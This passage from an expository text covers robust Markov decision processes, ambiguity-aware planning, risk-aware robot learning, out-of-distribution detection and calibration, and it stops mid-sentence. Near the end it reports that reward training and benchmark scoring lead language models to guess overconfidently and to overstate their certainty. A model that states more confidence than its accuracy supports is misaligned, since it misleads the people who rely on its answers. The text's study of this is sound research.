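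Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* why the problem is tractable when the opponent chooses separately in each state. Once the robot's policy is fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the allowed transition probabilities and whose reward is the robot's loss. Standard algorithms can therefore find the opponent's best response one state at a time.

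If the opponent's choices in different states can limit each other, even calculating the worst case for a known policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément shows this with an example equivalent to a robot that moves among N rooms and earns 1 each time it is in its home room. The opponent chooses the probability of each move, but the probabilities of entering each room from all the rooms must add up to 1. To keep the robot away from home for as long as possible, the opponent would send it through every other room exactly once before it returns. Calculating the worst case therefore reveals whether such a tour exists, which is NP-hard to determine.

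Rectangularity is also close to the weakest condition under which the worst-case Bellman equation works. Grand-Clément proves that if the equation gives the right answer for every reward function, starting point and discount factor, then the set of models must be s-rectangular, or become so once all mixtures of its members are added.

The drawback is that a rectangular set can include combinations that could never happen. Suppose an east wind makes the slip probability 0.3 on one patch and 0.05 on another, and a west wind does the reverse. The robot crosses both patches with probability 0.665 in either wind, but a rectangular planner calculates 0.49 because it uses 0.3 for both patches. Linking the patches does not always help, though. If a cold night raises the slip probability on all three patches together, the worst case is still 0.3 on each patch, and the probability of crossing all three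 is still 0.34.

### When the best policy is random

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that takes the same action whenever the robot is in the same state. With an s-rectangular set, the robot may have to randomise. In a version of one of Grand-Clément's examples, a robot delivers parcels through one of two doors, exactly one of which is open on each trip. The left door is open with an unknown probability between 0 and 1. A robot that always tries the left door may never deliver anything, but one that tosses a coin to choose a door delivers half its parcels on average, whatever the probability is.

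With an (s, a)-rectangular set, the opponent could close both doors, so tossing a coin would not help. An optimal policy for such a set never needs to randomise. For an s-rectangular set, the number of actions the robot must mix depends on how much is unknown about the state. With one unknown probability, the robot never needs to mix more than two. Grand-Clément adds that random policies can be hard to explain to the people who must use them, for example in healthcare.

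Learning works better than randomising when there is something to learn. Suppose the same door is always open, but the robot doesn't know which. It can try one at random, remember the result, and use the open door from then on. With γ = 0.9 and two steps per round trip, this is worth about 4.3, while tossing a coin on every trip is worth about 2.4. If the set of plausible probabilities also includes one half, no policy can guarantee more than about 2.4, because the robot might learn nothing about the next trip from earlier ones. Engineers who know that a fact is fixed therefore lose the benefit of learning if they describe it with a range of probabilities.

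### Limiting how often the worst case strikes

A robot is very unlikely to find all three icy patches at their worst. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) reduces the pessimism by limiting how many states can have probabilities that differ from their estimates. If the estimated probability of failure is 0.05 at each patch and only one patch can be as bad as 0.3, the worst-case probability of crossing all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.63.

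The planner can still work backwards if it adds a counter k to the state for the number of bad surprises the opponent has left:

v(s, k) = max over a of min{ estimated value with k left, worst-case value with k − 1 left }

At each step, the opponent either leaves the estimate unchanged or uses one of its k remaining surprises. Once k reaches zero, the planner uses the estimated probabilities. Tracking k multiplies the number of states by only one more than the limit on surprises, so the problem remains tractable.

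This can change what the robot does. Suppose a detour would get the robot across with probability 0.6. It should take the detour if all three patches could be bad, but cross the ice if only one could.

Whether a limit of one is reasonable depends on why patches turn bad. The table assumes that each patch has a slip probability of 0.3 on 10% of days and 0.05 on the others:

| Bad patches allowed | Worst-case chance of crossing | Days with more bad patches, if independent | Days with more, if all turn bad together |
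|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 27% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0% | 0% |

If a leaking pipe affects one patch at a time, a limit of one affected patch covers about 97% of days. If frost affects all the patches at once, the set excludes the true model on one day in ten, and on those days the chance of crossing is 0.34, below the guaranteed 0.63. Averaged over all days, the chance of crossing is about 0.8 in both cases, so a robot that always took the detour would usually be doing so unnecessarily.

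Another problem, Grand-Clément points out, is that the robot in this model knows how many surprises the opponent has used, but a real robot sees only whether it slipped. It can slip on a good patch or cross a bad one safely, so it can't be sure of the count. This doesn't matter if it has to commit before the first patch, but a robot that could turn back halfway would need to know the count to follow the optimal policy.

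### A planner with adjustable caution

Another way to reduce pessimism is to give some weight to the best case, as in the Hurwicz rule. *Feeling Optimistic?* (Beard, Butts and Gu, 2023) builds this into a planner called ambiguity attitude graph search. The robot plans with a simulator but has time to sample only a few possible futures, so its estimates of how likely each outcome is are uncertain even if the simulator is perfect.

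The planner represents this by assigning probability to groups of outcomes as well as to single ones. In an example from the paper, outcome A gets 0.1, outcome B gets 0.3, and the remaining 0.6 goes to "A or B". The probability of A could be anything from 0.1 to 0.7, so if A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, the action's expected value is between 1 and 7. The planner also sets aside some probability for the chance that its samples are misleading, and assumes that the reward in that case could be anything from the lowest possible to the highest.

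It then scores each action by

(1 − α) · lowest expected value + α · highest expected value

Here α weights the best case, so 0 is fully cautious and 1 is fully optimistic, the reverse of the earlier Hurwicz formula. With α = 0.25, the action above scores 2.5. The planner also passes this score back through its graph, so α affects the value of every later state as well as the final choice.

Beard and colleagues tested the planner in a sailing simulation on a 40-by-40 grid, with 500 trials from random starting points to random goals. The boat had a broken rudder and needed to avoid reefs along the edges. The wind in each cell had a 10% chance of shifting by 45 degrees at every step, so the same state almost never recurred. They compared the planner with UCT, a standard planner that does not account for ambiguity, and with GBOP, an established robust planner. Each planner could draw 500 samples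 from the simulator.

GBOP often got stuck in the reefs, while UCT and the new planner with α = 0 almost completely avoided them. The new planner was also fully cautious at that setting, so caution alone does not explain GBOP's failure. Beard and colleagues suggest that GBOP's confidence intervals were not informative enough when so many outcomes were possible, but they did not test this explanation.

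The fully cautious setting kept the boat safe but earned less reward than UCT. With a moderate α, the boat earned up to about 10% more than UCT but spent somewhat more time in the reefs. With α = 1, it took needless risks and earned lower rewards. The gain comes from one simulated task that the researchers designed to be highly ambiguous, and an engineer who had to choose α in advance might not find the best value. In another demonstration, a cautious agent sometimes had to plan 100 steps ahead to find a distant goal, while more optimistic agents explored unfamiliar areas when planning only 10 steps ahead.

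### Training robots for harsh conditions

A walking robot has too many states for a planner to list, so engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, often in a simulator. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) used CVaR to train a four-legged robot to do well in its worst trials as well as on average. They trained a family of policies with different levels of caution, and a bandit algorithm chose among them as the robot walked.

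CVaR is a worst case over a set of probability distributions. Grand-Clément explains that the average result in the worst fraction λ of cases equals the lowest expected result over all distributions that make no outcome more than 1/λ times as likely as it is under the original distribution. With the estimated slip probabilities, the robot fails to cross the ice 14% of the time. At λ = 0.2, the opponent can multiply that by 5, to 71%. The limit applies to the whole journey rather than to each patch, so the set isn't rectangular. An outcome that never occurs in the simulator keeps a probability of zero, however small λ is.

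Zeng and Dixit tested the policies in eight new simulated settings with changes to the robot's dynamics, its contact with the ground, its sensor noise or the terrain. Their method achieved nearly twice both the average and the worst-case performance of the methods they compared it with. They also tested it on a physical Unitree Go2 robot on terrain it had not encountered before. The bandit algorithm found the best policy within two minutes of operation, using only the total reward from each trial. The robot therefore doesn't have to be equally cautious everywhere, but it has to try policies that may be wrong for the terrain before it can rule them out. It may stumble during those two minutes, which may be acceptable on grass but not near a cliff.

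Some robots instead estimate what they don't know. In *Beyond Robustness*, Chang, Nai and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to carry an unknown load that moves around. The robot infers the load's motion without external sensors and adjusts its gait to steady the load. In simulation, the method beat the alternatives at resisting sudden loads, stabilizing them and carrying heavy ones over rough ground, and it also worked on a real robot. A robot that can estimate its load doesn't have to walk as if it were carrying the worst one. But this works only for unknowns that the robot can sense in time, which may not include ice under its next step.

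*Randomized Optimal Control Problem via Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (Li, Fei and Fei, 2025) presents a theory of robust learning for systems that act continuously instead of in steps. It assumes that the strength of random disturbances lies somewhere in a range. Li, Fei and Fei estimate this range by dividing the data into batches and taking the smallest and largest batch variances. In the case they solve in full, the best policy adds normally distributed random variation to its actions, and the amount depends on the range. The batches need to be large, because with only ten measurements each, their variances would differ widely by chance even if the strength of the disturbances never changed.

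### Choosing the set, and what happens when it misses the truth

Designers usually build the set for a robust MDP by estimating each transition probability from data and allowing every distribution within some distance of the estimate. If that distance is relative entropy from the estimate, an event with an estimated probability of zero stays at zero, so a robot with no crashes in its data would plan as if crashes were impossible. Limiting the total change in the probabilities avoids this, but it can let the opponent send the robot to the worst place on the map, such as a staircase on another floor, unless the designers list which transitions are physically possible.

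If the data come from a fixed environment, the robot's true expected reward is at least the calculated worst case whenever the set contains the true model, so this bound holds with at least the probability that the set contains that model. That probability can be low when the model has many parts. If each of 100 state–action pairs has an independent 95% confidence interval, all the intervals are right only 0.6% of the time. To be 95% sure of all 100, the designers could use 99.95% intervals, which are nearly 1.8 times as wide for normally distributed errors. The resulting policy may be very cautious, even if each interval seemed reasonable on its own.

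The guarantee can still hold when the true model is outside the set. If the real slip probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the first is outside the range, but the robot crosses with probability 0.49, well above the guaranteed minimum of 0.34. If all three are 0.5, the probability of crossing falls to 0.125. The robot cannot detect this failure from the plan, because the worst-case calculation uses the designers' set without checking it against what happens.

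A wider range of slip probabilities would cover that case, but not an unforeseen situation such as the ice breaking.

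## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

If cracked ice looks unlike anything in the robot's training data, software may be able to detect the difference, even though nobody planned for cracked ice. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source or process than the training data. An OOD detector computes a score for each input, compares the score with a threshold, and either accepts the input as familiar or flags it.

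An input can be unfamiliar in two ways. In a covariate shift, the labels still apply, as when fog covers a street the robot knows. In a semantic shift, the correct label is missing, as when a horse walks in front of a classifier whose only labels are "clear path", "person" and "vehicle".

Engineers can set the threshold without any unfamiliar data, usually so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Researchers then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector also accepts, called the miss rate or, in most papers, FPR@95. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

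### What the score can measure

The cheapest score is the classifier's own confidence, usually its highest softmax probability. The softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so raw scores of 1, −3 and −3.5 give "clear path" the same 0.97 as the earlier 5, 1 and 0.5. The energy score keeps the overall level, which is often lower for unfamiliar images:

E = log Σ exp(z(j))

It is about 5.0 for the earlier raw scores and 1.0 for the new ones, so a threshold of 3 would accept the first image and flag the second.

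Confidence fails as a score when the classifier is sure about something new. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then tested it on dogs. It labelled dogs as trucks almost as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Confidence also fails when the classifier is rightly unsure about something familiar, such as a photograph with several valid labels. When the team used confidence to separate such photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, from photographs of things outside those classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

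A second family of scores measures how far an input's embedding lies from those of the training images. The best-known version is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = min over c of √[(h − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(c))]

In this formula, h is the new image's embedding, μ(c) is the average embedding for label c, and the matrix Σ describes how embeddings ordinarily vary around those averages. If embeddings had two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 5, an image that differed from the average by 5 units in the first number alone would have a distance of 5, while one that differed by 5 units in the second alone would have a distance of 1. The score works much better with some networks than with others. Müller and Hein, in *Mahalanobis++*, trace this to large differences in the lengths of the embeddings, and reduce the problem by rescaling every embedding to the same length.

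Distance between embeddings can help detect an unfamiliar input only if the network represents how that input differs from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, a task that did not require separating cats from dogs. Dogs had nearly the same embeddings as cats, and the AUROC for detecting dogs as unfamiliar was 0.537.

A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over whole inputs without needing labels, and the detector flags inputs with low density. But density depends on details that may not matter. In an example adapted from Li and colleagues, half of the training photographs show 1,000 breeds of dog and half show 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is will give a typical dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat breed, so the detector will treat ordinary dogs as far more unusual than ordinary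 cats.

A more accurate generative model can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs are numbers from normal distributions centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 gives 0.92, because it assigns lower density to higher numbers and the unfamiliar numbers happen to be higher. If the unfamiliar numbers were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08.

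Bayes' theorem shows what is missing. The probability that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and the training data provide only the denominator. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend likelihood ratios as a principled method rather than a patch for density scores. That seems right, but somebody still has to supply a model of the unfamiliar data for the numerator.

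An ensemble of networks can score an input by how much the networks' predictions differ. The usual formula takes the entropy of the average prediction, which measures how spread out it is, and subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions. If one network gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each label, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the score is about 0.53. If both networks give 0.5 to each label, as they might for an ambiguous image, the score is 0 because their predictions are identical.

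This score fails when the networks agree about something new. That can become more common as familiar data accumulate, because the networks then have less room to differ. Scores based only on the entropy of the average also flag familiar inputs. In a laser-scanned driving scene from *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025), an ensemble missed an unfamiliar placard but flagged the ordinary border between a sidewalk and some plants. Credal predictors are another option, since the sets in Löhr and colleagues' method grow when there is little training evidence near the input.

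### Unusual features and unfamiliar sources

Li and colleagues argue that the failures of detectors built on classifiers have a common cause. These detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual or its label is uncertain, rather than whether the input came from a different source. Training a network only to separate familiar classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else.

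Li and colleagues tested how much error a better score could remove by training a linear classifier on embeddings from four ImageNet networks. They gave it labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector would have. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the unfamiliar images in the harder collections from the familiar ones. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a non-linear classifier might have found differences that a linear one could not.

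They then restricted the Mahalanobis score to the most helpful directions in the embedding, which they chose using the unfamiliar images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped most with one collection of images made it harder to detect others, so engineers can't choose the best directions until they know what the robot will encounter.

The popular remedies did not solve the problem either. Combining confidence with distance helped on some datasets but not on others. Adding an "unknown" label worked only for things that resembled the training examples of that label. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "unknown", recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters or mice. Larger networks trained on more data did better, but the oracle's AUROC was still below 0.95 for the largest network,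 and real detectors did worse than the oracle.

Later work mostly supports this diagnosis. Balachandran (2026) calls it complementary to the results in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, which come from 19 tests on seven data sets. A classifier given labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, but no detector fitted only to familiar data matched this performance.

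*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for optimism about the networks themselves. It tested models that match images with text. The detector compared each image with the names of the 1,000 familiar classes and a list of other names, and flagged images that matched the other names better. The best of eight models missed 51% of unfamiliar images when a language model suggested the other names, but 6% when the list included the correct names. That model could therefore represent most of the relevant differences, but the detector needed the correct names to pick them out.

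The argument is a good reason not to assume that an input contains nothing new just because a detector accepts it. There is less reason to abandon detectors altogether, since a robot can still benefit from one that flags horses but misses dogs that look like cats.

### Why no detector can be guaranteed to work

How well a detector works depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, and this dependence is partly a mathematical limit. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) consider methods that train only on familiar examples and then face a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if a single method's expected error approaches the lowest possible error as the examples increase, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that might occur. They prove that if every pair is possible, detection is not learnable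 with any useful class of detectors.

Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unfamiliar ones from 0.5 to 1.5, so an input of 0.7 could be either. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, accepting all inputs between 0.5 and 1 gives an error rate of 5%, and flagging them all as unfamiliar gives 45%. If nine in ten are unfamiliar, the two error rates swap. The training data look the same in both cases, so no method can learn from them which rule is better.

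Even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable because any finite set of examples leaves gaps where the unfamiliar inputs could lie. Fang and colleagues proved this for classes of detectors with limited complexity. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that it doesn't help to allow detectors of any complexity, or to let the method use as many examples as each particular distribution requires.

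Stronger assumptions make guarantees possible. If engineers know that every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every possible familiar one, the detector can accept inputs within τ of a training example and flag all others. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. If that region has a limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri can also say in advance how many examples are enough.

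That number can be enormous. If the familiar region is a cube ten times as wide as τ, covering it takes at least 5 examples in one dimension and about 4 billion in ten. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, which lowers the number, but engineers rarely know τ or have a good reason to think such a gap exists.

Detectors may still perform well in practice, because Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks may have convenient properties that the worst cases in these theorems lack. Fang and colleagues, who extended their results to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. An engineer who chooses a detector therefore assumes something about what unfamiliar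 inputs look like, and that assumption is hardest to justify for situations nobody has foreseen.

### What the benchmarks show

OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, divides unfamiliar collections into near and far. Genç and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, explain that near collections resemble the training classes in meaning or appearance, while far ones differ more. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on these and other collections, using a large ImageNet classifier called EVA02-L. The table shows the lowest miss rate that any of the 21 achieved on some of them:

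| Unfamiliar images | Lowest miss rate | What the best score used |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 1.2% | Embeddings and raw scores |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 5.8% | Embedding distance |
| NINCO (hand-checked new classes) | 16.9% | Embedding distance |
| Textures | 21.2% | Embedding distance |
| SSB-hard (new classes close to known ones) | 33.1% | Embeddings and raw scores |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | Embedding distance |

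The figures are optimistic because they come from picking the best detector for each collection after seeing the results, whereas an engineer would have to pick one in advance.

The team built its own collection, Fi-ImageNet-1k, from 655 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a fish called a Denison barb but is labelled as an electric ray. These photographs went through the same selection process as those of familiar classes, so a detector can't rely on differences in how they were collected. Some older collections of images meant to be unfamiliar include pictures of familiar classes, which makes a detector that correctly accepts those pictures look worse than it is.

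Benchmarks can also make a detector look better than it is. Researchers train some detectors on unfamiliar images and commonly test them on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested such detectors on collections not used in training. For a linear detector applied to embeddings, the AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.7% with ImageNet as the familiar data and from 94.5% to 74.7% with CIFAR-100. Most of the apparent benefit came from learning to recognise a particular collection. On CIFAR-100, a simple score that used no unfamiliar images reached 80.8%, so the extra training made detection worse on new collections. Tuning only a single number on a separate validation collection did not inflate the results in this way.

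Mistakes in building a benchmark can matter even more. Balachandran found that a detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, were in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

OpenOOD's near and far tests leave out several kinds of shift that matter to robots. They contain photographs of new classes but do not test fog, motion blur or a new camera as separate changes. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes a harder "full-spectrum" version that adds altered ImageNet images and counts them as familiar, so flagging them lowers a detector's score. Neither version tests familiar objects behaving unusually over time, such as a car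 rolling backwards down a hill. Detecting that may require a monitor that tracks the whole trajectory.

Detectors that work well on photographs may not work well on other kinds of data. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that most detectors were developed on natural images, and that some can miss even inputs that are extremely different from their training data.

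A score with a high AUROC also may not show what has changed. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), several detectors separated familiar images well from butterflies, handwritten digits and deliberately altered photographs. But the scores for these unfamiliar groups overlapped heavily, which made the groups much harder to tell apart. A robot with only such a score could not distinguish a dirty lens that it should clean from an unfamiliar object that it should avoid.

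### When most alarms are false

Test sets often contain thousands of unfamiliar inputs, but a working robot may meet very few. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1.9%, are correct.

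In general, the share of alarms that are real is

d · r / [d · r + f · (1 − r)]

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and r is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, known as the base rate. With d at 95%, the results are:

| Unfamiliar inputs | Real alarms, if f = 5% | Real alarms, if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 49% |
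| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 9% |

AUROC does not show this problem because it does not depend on the base rate. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a test on laser scans of roads in which one detector had an AUROC of 94.5% but an average precision of only 2.1%. Average precision is the share of flagged points that are truly unfamiliar, averaged over different thresholds. The best version of the paper's own method had an AUROC only five points higher, at 99.5%, but an average precision of 74%.

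Whether a robot should stop for an alarm also depends on the losses from stopping and from driving on. The earlier delivery robot lost 1,000 units by driving into an obstacle and 40 by waiting, so it should wait when the chance of a collision is above 4%. Suppose familiar inputs are safe and every unfamiliar one leads to a collision if the robot drives on. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the chance of a collision after an alarm is 1.9%, and the robot should drive on. If one in 100 is unfamiliar, the chance is 16%, and it should wait.

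In a new town, nobody may be able to justify either base rate, so the probability that an alarm is correct is also ambiguous. If the base rate could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a maxmin robot waits at every alarm. It would then stop for at least one input in 20, and nearly all of those stops would be unnecessary.

Requiring three alarms in a row removes fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because successive camera frames are nearly identical. A puddle that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two. If errors were independent and one scene in 1,000 was unfamiliar, the requirement would raise the share of real alarms to about 87%, and the detector would still catch 86% of unfamiliar scenes.

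In *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ma, Zou and Liu treat the stream of inputs as a series of statistical tests and control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This rate matters to whoever has to respond to the alarms. However, if unfamiliar inputs are rare and their scores overlap with those of familiar ones, keeping the rate low means raising fewer alarms and missing more unfamiliar inputs.

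### An unfamiliar scene may be easy, and a familiar one hard

Even a correct alarm may not require any action, because an unfamiliar input can be harmless. A robot can drive safely past a mural unlike anything in its training data, yet bump into a glass door of a kind it has seen a hundred times because it still can't handle such doors.

*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, compares a network's errors on familiar and unfamiliar materials in 264 settings. In some settings, the errors were no larger on the unfamiliar materials. Detectors based on distance or density responded most strongly where the errors grew. A low AUROC where the errors did not grow may therefore be harmless, because the detector missed a difference that did not increase the network's errors.

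The same may be true of one result that Li and colleagues count as a failure. They tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Confidence scores accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from a different collection, based on image captions. But those pairs have the same three possible answers, so the model might judge most of them correctly. Accepting them is a mistake if the aim is to identify their source, but not if it is to avoid wrong answers.

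Conversely, a confidence score can be useful even when it flags a familiar input. If a person is leaning against a parked car, the classifier may give "person" and "vehicle" similar scores, so its confidence in either is low. An OOD benchmark would count this as a false alarm, but the robot might be right to slow down.

Training a network to detect unfamiliar inputs can also make it less accurate. In outlier exposure, engineers train a classifier to be unsure about a set of extra images. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that came from other sources or had added noise and blur. A robot trained this way might be better at flagging a horse as unfamiliar but worse at recognising a person in fog. The team argues that when changes are mild, it is often better for a system to keep working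 than to raise an alarm.

Greater accuracy on familiar images does not always make a network better at detecting unfamiliar ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently. As accuracy on familiar images increased, average detection performance first rose and then fell.

Engineers can estimate competence directly by counting successes and failures, as with the thousand logged kerb crossings. They have no such count for an unfamiliar surface, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) alarm indicates only that the success rate from the kerbs may not apply there.

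## Calibrating confidence, and what a changed world does to the guarantee

Counting successes and failures on familiar inputs also lets engineers correct a system's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence, at every level, matches how often it is right, as in the earlier count of images scored at 0.97.

### Measuring and correcting confidence

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort test predictions into bins by confidence, then compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

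ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.97 and are right 90% of the time, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and are right 68% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.05.

A classifier's confidence can be unhelpful even when its ECE is low. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its correct predictions from its wrong ones. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and forecasters get their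 best expected score by reporting what they believe.

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a constant T before applying the softmax:

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Engineers choose the T that gives the highest probability to the correct labels of held-out examples. With T = 2, the earlier raw scores of 5, 1 and 0.5 give "clear path" a confidence of 0.81 instead of 0.97. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

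This one number can greatly improve calibration on familiar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer image classifiers were underconfident on ImageNet, whereas older ones had tended to be overconfident. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one of the newer classifiers, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016.

### What happens under cloud

Because T is fixed, temperature scaling treats the same raw scores in the same way in sunshine and in snow. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial photographs, to which they added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. They fitted T on 400 clean images, since engineers rarely have damaged ones in advance. At the third level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and confidence did not fall nearly as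 far:

| Networks first trained on | ECE, clean images | ECE, cloud | ECE, cloud, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Declining to answer on the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to almost nothing as the damage grew, because the model made so many of its errors with high confidence. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, a model that keeps a distribution over possible functions, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

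Distribution shift can sometimes improve calibration. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, the expected calibration error of the newer classifiers fell as the images were corrupted more heavily. These classifiers started out underconfident, and their accuracy dropped faster than their confidence, which brought the two closer together. Temperature scaling had already removed the underconfidence, so under severe corruption it could leave a classifier worse calibrated than no correction at all. When the team retrained such networks on medical images and corrupted those images, calibration worsened, as it usually does under shift.

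In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner, to find ways to improve calibration. Starting from a large pretrained network and averaging several networks both helped. For a single network, adding a few unrelated images, in this case of textures, to the calibration data helped most. But better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on familiar images, so engineers have to decide which conditions matter more before they know which they will face.

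### What language models say about their own confidence

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 language models 200 unpublished four-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. Guessing at random and always reporting 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so these gaps don't reflect calibration alone, and one volunteer is a weak human baseline.

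Newer models can still be badly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* is a September 2026 audit of models that answer questions by searching for evidence. In it, GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on plain questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried among other material.

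The gap was much larger on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed those already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model gave these an average chance of 62% and settled nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a forecast of 10% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093.

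Yet the model's estimates were of some use in deciding which conjectures to try first, unlike the flat forecast, which gave every conjecture the same chance. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, but only 5 of the other 70. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat, because choosing problems for their high estimates favors overestimates, even if the model's errors average out over all open problems.

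Even the ranking of answers by confidence can fail. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a task on which the confidence of five out of six leading models either carried no information about whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong. It also cites evidence that training a model to imitate text tends to leave it calibrated, while training it with rewards makes it overconfident. If a correct answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake, guessing can only help a model's score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) finds this incentive in most of the benchmarks and reward models that developers use.

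### Training a model to abstain

An obvious remedy is to charge for mistakes. Suppose a user wants answers only when the chance of being right is above p. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −p/(1 − p). If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward for answering is

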